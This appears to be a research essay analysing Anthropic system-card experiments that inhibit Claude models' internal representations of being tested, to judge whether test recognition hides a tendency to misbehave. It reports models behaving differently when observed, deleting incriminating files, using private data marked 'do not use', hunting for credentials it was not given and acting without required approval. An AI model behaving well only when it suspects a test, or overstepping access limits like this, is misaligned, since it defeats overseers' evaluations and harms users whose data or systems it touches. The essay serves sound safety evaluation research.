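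Both harmful and safe behavior can return quickly after training has weakened it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models tend to return quickly to what they learned in their initial training when later training pushes them that way. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found that after further training had weakened a model's alignment, the model relearned safe behavior faster than it had learned it the first time. Safe and unsafe tendencies can both leave traces that are hard to see in the model's answers.

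Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried to remove the toxic tendency directly by training a model until its internal states for toxic and harmless continuations became hard to tell apart. They call current alignment methods "output suppressors" and argue for erasing the internal representation instead. After further training, their models were less toxic than models trained with DPO, but they had also started out less toxic, and in some tests their toxicity rose by about as much. Lower final toxicity is useful in practice, but the size of the rise is better evidence of whether the tendency was still there.

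## Test recognition and misbehavior in Claude models

A model that behaves well in a safety test may have no tendency to misbehave, or it may have one that is suppressed when it recognizes the test. Apollo Research, an outside organization, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found low rates of deception. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained the low rates. Anthropic has since tried to measure the effect of this awareness by weakening its models' internal representations of being tested. It describes these experiments in its system cards, which are reports on new models.

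### Two effects of a test scenario

Suppose a test gives a model a motive and an opportunity to delete evidence of its own misconduct. This directly makes deletion more likely. But the scenario also looks artificial, so the model recognizes that it is being tested, which makes deletion less likely.

In an invented example, the model deletes the evidence in 8 percent of runs if it does not suspect a test and never does so if it does. Write x for the scenario, x* for an ordinary task with no such opportunity, M for recognition and Y for the rate of misbehavior:

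Y(x*, M(x*)) = 0

Y(x, M(x*)) = 0.08

Y(x, M(x)) = 0

Natural direct effect = 0.08 − 0 = 0.08

Noising effect through recognition = 0 − 0.08 = −0.08

Net effect = 0.08 − 0.08 = 0

This is inconsistent mediation with a degree of suppression of 1. The −0.08 is entirely an interaction effect, because in an ordinary task there is no misbehavior for recognition to prevent. A model with no tendency to misbehave would also have a net effect of 0, so only an intervention on recognition could distinguish the two models.

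Recognition can exactly cancel the scenario's effect on the misbehavior rate without being equally strong, because the rate cannot fall below zero. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever some internal score exceeds 0, and the scenario adds 2 to it while recognition subtracts 5. The total is −3. Removing 40 percent of the recognition raises the total to 2 − 3 = −1, so the model still behaves well. An experiment that weakens recognition without eliminating it can therefore miss a real tendency to misbehave.

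### Claude Sonnet 4.5

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being tested. Ten were learned features. Four of these, including one labeled "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on misbehavior tests during training. The researchers found the other six features less systematically, such as by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested.

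The remaining four directions were contrastive vectors. To make each one, the researchers subtracted the model's activations on one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from its activations on another, such as "The following is a fictional scenario".

They inhibited each direction by subtracting a multiple of it from the residual stream at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without garbling the output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

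| Test | Responses that mentioned testing, before inhibition | Misaligned actions, before inhibition | Misaligned actions, under inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios that tempt the model to act unethically | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the 100 tempting scenarios, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. For most directions, inhibition led to misaligned actions in 0 to 5 percent of cases. Inhibiting ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other features reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misaligned actions. One or two cases in 100 are weak evidence, but 8 or 9 are hard to attribute to chance when ten random features produced none. The random features are a poorer control for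 the contrastive vectors because those vectors varied in size.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the tempting scenarios and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios without any intervention. Sonnet 4.5 therefore did better than its predecessor even with its test recognition weakened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in parts of the evaluation where it lacked the context to know it was being tested.

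Inhibition had a stronger effect on a version from earlier in training. Inhibiting almost any of the directions stopped that version from mentioning tests, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that test recognition accounts for some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in ways that do not depend on it.

In a further experiment, another model played the user in 50 longer conversations. Inhibiting "fake or suspicious content" or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of misbehavior, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The tested model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. In one conversation, it trained a classifier on private user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the stated policy.

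### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated it for the Claude Opus 4.6 *System Card*, published in February 2026. This time the researchers subtracted four contrastive vectors at every layer, each at a strength of one-tenth the average size of the activations in the middle layer. For controls, they made vectors from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

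The measurements of misbehavior came mainly from automated audits, in which one model invents situations for another and a model scores the results. Only the vector contrasting testing with ordinary conversation had a clear effect. Inhibiting it reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehavior, to a level above that of Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

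Most of the other results were null. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero under every intervention, as did scores for deceiving users and for flattery. Accuracy on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly either, so the researchers found no sign that the model was hiding its knowledge during tests.

The null result for blackmail is weaker than it looks because inhibition did not fully remove recognition. The researchers took activations from 50 random tokens in each transcript and used another model to describe them in words. Signs of unspoken recognition were very common without inhibition and much less common with it, but their rate was still fairly high. As in the example with a score of −1, the remaining recognition could have been enough to prevent the behavior.

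Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. The researchers made three vectors from prompts about an agent that recognizes a test, is being monitored, or behaves differently when observed. Inhibiting any of them reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehavior, though misbehavior stayed below that of the unmodified Opus 4.6. Cooperation with misuse again increased the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Irrelevant control vectors had smaller effects or no significant effect.

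The researchers also measured how often the model recognized a test without saying so. They found signs of recognition in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in the audits, most of which did not mention it, and in only seven of about 2,700 turns in transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic. The scenarios that most often produced unspoken recognition did not have obviously different alignment scores from the rest. If recognition strongly improved behavior, the scores would probably differ, unless those scenarios also tempted the model more to misbehave.

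### Claude Mythos 5 and later models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes tests of Mythos 5 on 200 scenarios, chosen partly because they often led the model to mention testing. The researchers reduced the strength from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Inhibited vector | Mentions of testing | Misbehavior |
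|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when observed | Fell significantly | Rose significantly |
| Being monitored | No significant fall | Rose |
| Testing versus conversation | Within the range of the controls | Within the range of the controls |
| Five irrelevant control vectors | No consistent change | Changes comparable to or smaller than those in the first row |

The control results make the increase in misbehavior hard to interpret. If sentences about trains can change misbehavior by a comparable amount, some of the increase may be unrelated to tests. The testing-versus-conversation vector, the only one with a clear effect in Opus 4.6, had no more effect here than the controls, possibly because of the lower strength.

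Inhibiting the vector for behaving differently when observed had its largest effects on two behaviors: the model more often accepted authorization claims it could not verify, and more often acted without a required approval. Self-preservation and help with weapons of mass destruction stayed rare under every intervention. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often wrote in its reasoning that there was a problem and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may do more to make the model act on a problem than to make it notice one.

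Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes audits of how often a model took seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation was not real. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm in such scenarios. If recognition makes a model more careful in some scenarios and less careful in others, the effects can cancel out when averaged across scenarios.

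### Features with a dual role

All these experiments depend on researchers knowing what a direction does. Another part of the Mythos Preview card shows how unreliable that knowledge can be. In an episode Anthropic studied, an early version of the model had to submit a code change but lacked the credentials to sign it, so it searched the system for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

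Weakening this feature reduced the searching, as would be expected if the feature promoted it. The model pursued the task by ordinary means and never considered looking for credentials. But moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other episodes, moderate strengthening increased the misbehavior, and only greater strengthening reduced it.

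Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent the content of a forbidden action, which makes the model more likely to think of it, but also carry a negative connotation, which can trigger refusal when the feature is strong enough. Suppose each unit of a feature adds 1 to the tendency to act, and each unit above 2 also subtracts 3 through refusal. As the feature rises from 0 to 2, the tendency rises from 0 to 2, but when the feature reaches 3, the tendency falls back to 0. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the feature's starting value and how far the researcher moves it.

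No one could have predicted this from the feature's label, which describes the texts in which the feature is active and not how it affects the output. To look for the negative connotation, the researchers compared the feature's direction with directions for various emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, so this supports the explanation only modestly.

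In a separate experiment on destructive actions during coding, strengthening the emotion directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, which the researchers had not expected of positive emotions. Strengthening the directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

### What inhibition measures

In the invented example, the direct effect of 0.08 is the misbehavior that appears when recognition takes its ordinary value and nothing else changes. Subtracting a vector does not guarantee either condition. It changes recognition by an unknown amount, which may leave much of it in place or push the model past its ordinary state, toward treating an implausible scenario as certainly real. The vector may also encode other information, such as general caution.

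Suppose inhibition lowers recognition by r units and caution by k units. If their effects on misbehavior add up:

Change in misbehavior = −(r × effect of recognition) − (k × effect of caution)

Suppose inhibition removes one unit of recognition and half a unit of caution. If each unit of recognition lowers misbehavior by 0.04 and each unit of caution lowers it by 0.08, misbehavior rises by 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It also rises by 0.08 if recognition has no effect and each unit of caution lowers misbehavior by 0.16. The same result could therefore come from a model whose recognition of tests reduces misbehavior or from one whose recognition has no effect on it.

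The 8–9 percent for Sonnet 4.5 equals the direct effect only if the vector changed recognition alone and brought it to its ordinary value. The true direct effect could be larger if the vector left some recognition in place, or smaller if the vector removed caution that the model would have kept in real use.

Even an inhibition without side effects would not show how recognizing a test affects behavior. In the long conversations with Sonnet 4.5, the interventions that most reduced mentions of testing also tended to increase misbehavior the most. An internal representation could cause both the mentions and the good behavior, or mentioning the test could itself improve behavior. In one of the tempting scenarios, inhibition led the model to delete incriminating files even though its original response had not mentioned a test, which favors the first explanation, at least in that case. Recognition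 could also improve behavior without any strategy to deceive testers, since, as Anthropic notes, recognizing a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Three explanations for the misbehavior

Inhibition could have revealed a tendency that test recognition was suppressing. It could also have broadly damaged the model, or removed a form of caution unrelated to tests.

The best evidence that the intervention uncovered a tendency to misbehave comes from Sonnet 4.5, where intervening on random features produced no misaligned actions. The model's behavior without intervention also provides some evidence. The "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on the tempting scenarios during training, while misbehavior on them fell. The researchers also collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among those that did not mention testing, the activity of four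 recognition features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance, even when measured on the prompts alone. But the features explained only a small part of the variation, and the correlation could arise if the more suspicious prompts were also less tempting.

The control vectors make general damage to the model hardest to dismiss in Mythos 5. In Sonnet 4.5, the random features are evidence against general damage, but the inhibited model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning aloud about it, which is consistent with damage because such silence is unusual when the model misbehaves without intervention. Anthropic accepts that the intervention may have degraded the model's reasoning. In Opus 4.6, stable biology scores and almost no garbled text show that the model still worked, though a model can answer biology questions correctly while its judgment is impaired.

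Loss of caution would explain why most of the additional misbehavior was going along with other people's harmful requests. Aranguri and Bloom found that the testing-versus-conversation vector may also affect how friendly and conversational a model is, and Anthropic confirmed this in some internal experiments. A friendlier model might comply more readily whether or not it suspects a test. Steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions can also increase harmful actions, although neither direction targets recognition.

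In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic replies that its contrastive prompts do not mention good or bad behavior and that its features do not appear to represent ethics. The dual-role features weaken the second point, since a feature can trigger refusal even if its label does not mention refusal. The first point also holds for the one vector that had a clear effect in Opus 4.6, but not for every vector in the Mythos experiments. The vector with the clearest effect in Mythos 5 came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed, which concern conduct as well as observation.

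A related experiment on another version of Mythos 5 shows that a model can respond to being judged without hiding misconduct. The researchers inhibited the model's awareness that its coding work would be graded. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and said less often that it had followed instructions. Its scores in training fell, but the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehavior.

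The evidence that recognizing a test holds back a tendency to misbehave is therefore moderate for Sonnet 4.5 in one set of scenarios and weak for Mythos 5. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the controls make general damage to the model a less likely explanation, but a loss of caution fits the pattern of compliance about as well as an uncovered tendency to misbehave does.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inhibiting the same vectors in scenarios where the model shows little sign of recognizing a test. If misbehavior rose just as much there, loss of caution or general damage would be the better explanation. If it rose only in equally tempting scenarios where recognition was common, reduced recognition would be the better explanation. Anthropic already has suitable scenarios in its audits based on real coding sessions, which produced the least recognition in Mythos 5.

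Sorting scenarios in this way requires a reliable measure of recognition. Anthropic compared three for Mythos 5: projections onto contrastive vectors, verbal descriptions of activations, and the model's own rating of how artificial a conversation seemed. All three distinguished tests from real use, but they correlated only weakly with each other. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates recognition. It also notes that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the inhibition experiment on Mythos 5, where Mythos Preview conducted the audits.

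The importance of these results outside tests depends on whether real situations also make the model suspect a test. Some audit scenarios are so strange that a model might suspect one even if they really happened. Recognition would then restrain the model in real use too, and the ordinary test score would be a better guide to its behavior there than the score with recognition inhibited. Anthropic can't yet tell whether this happens, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.
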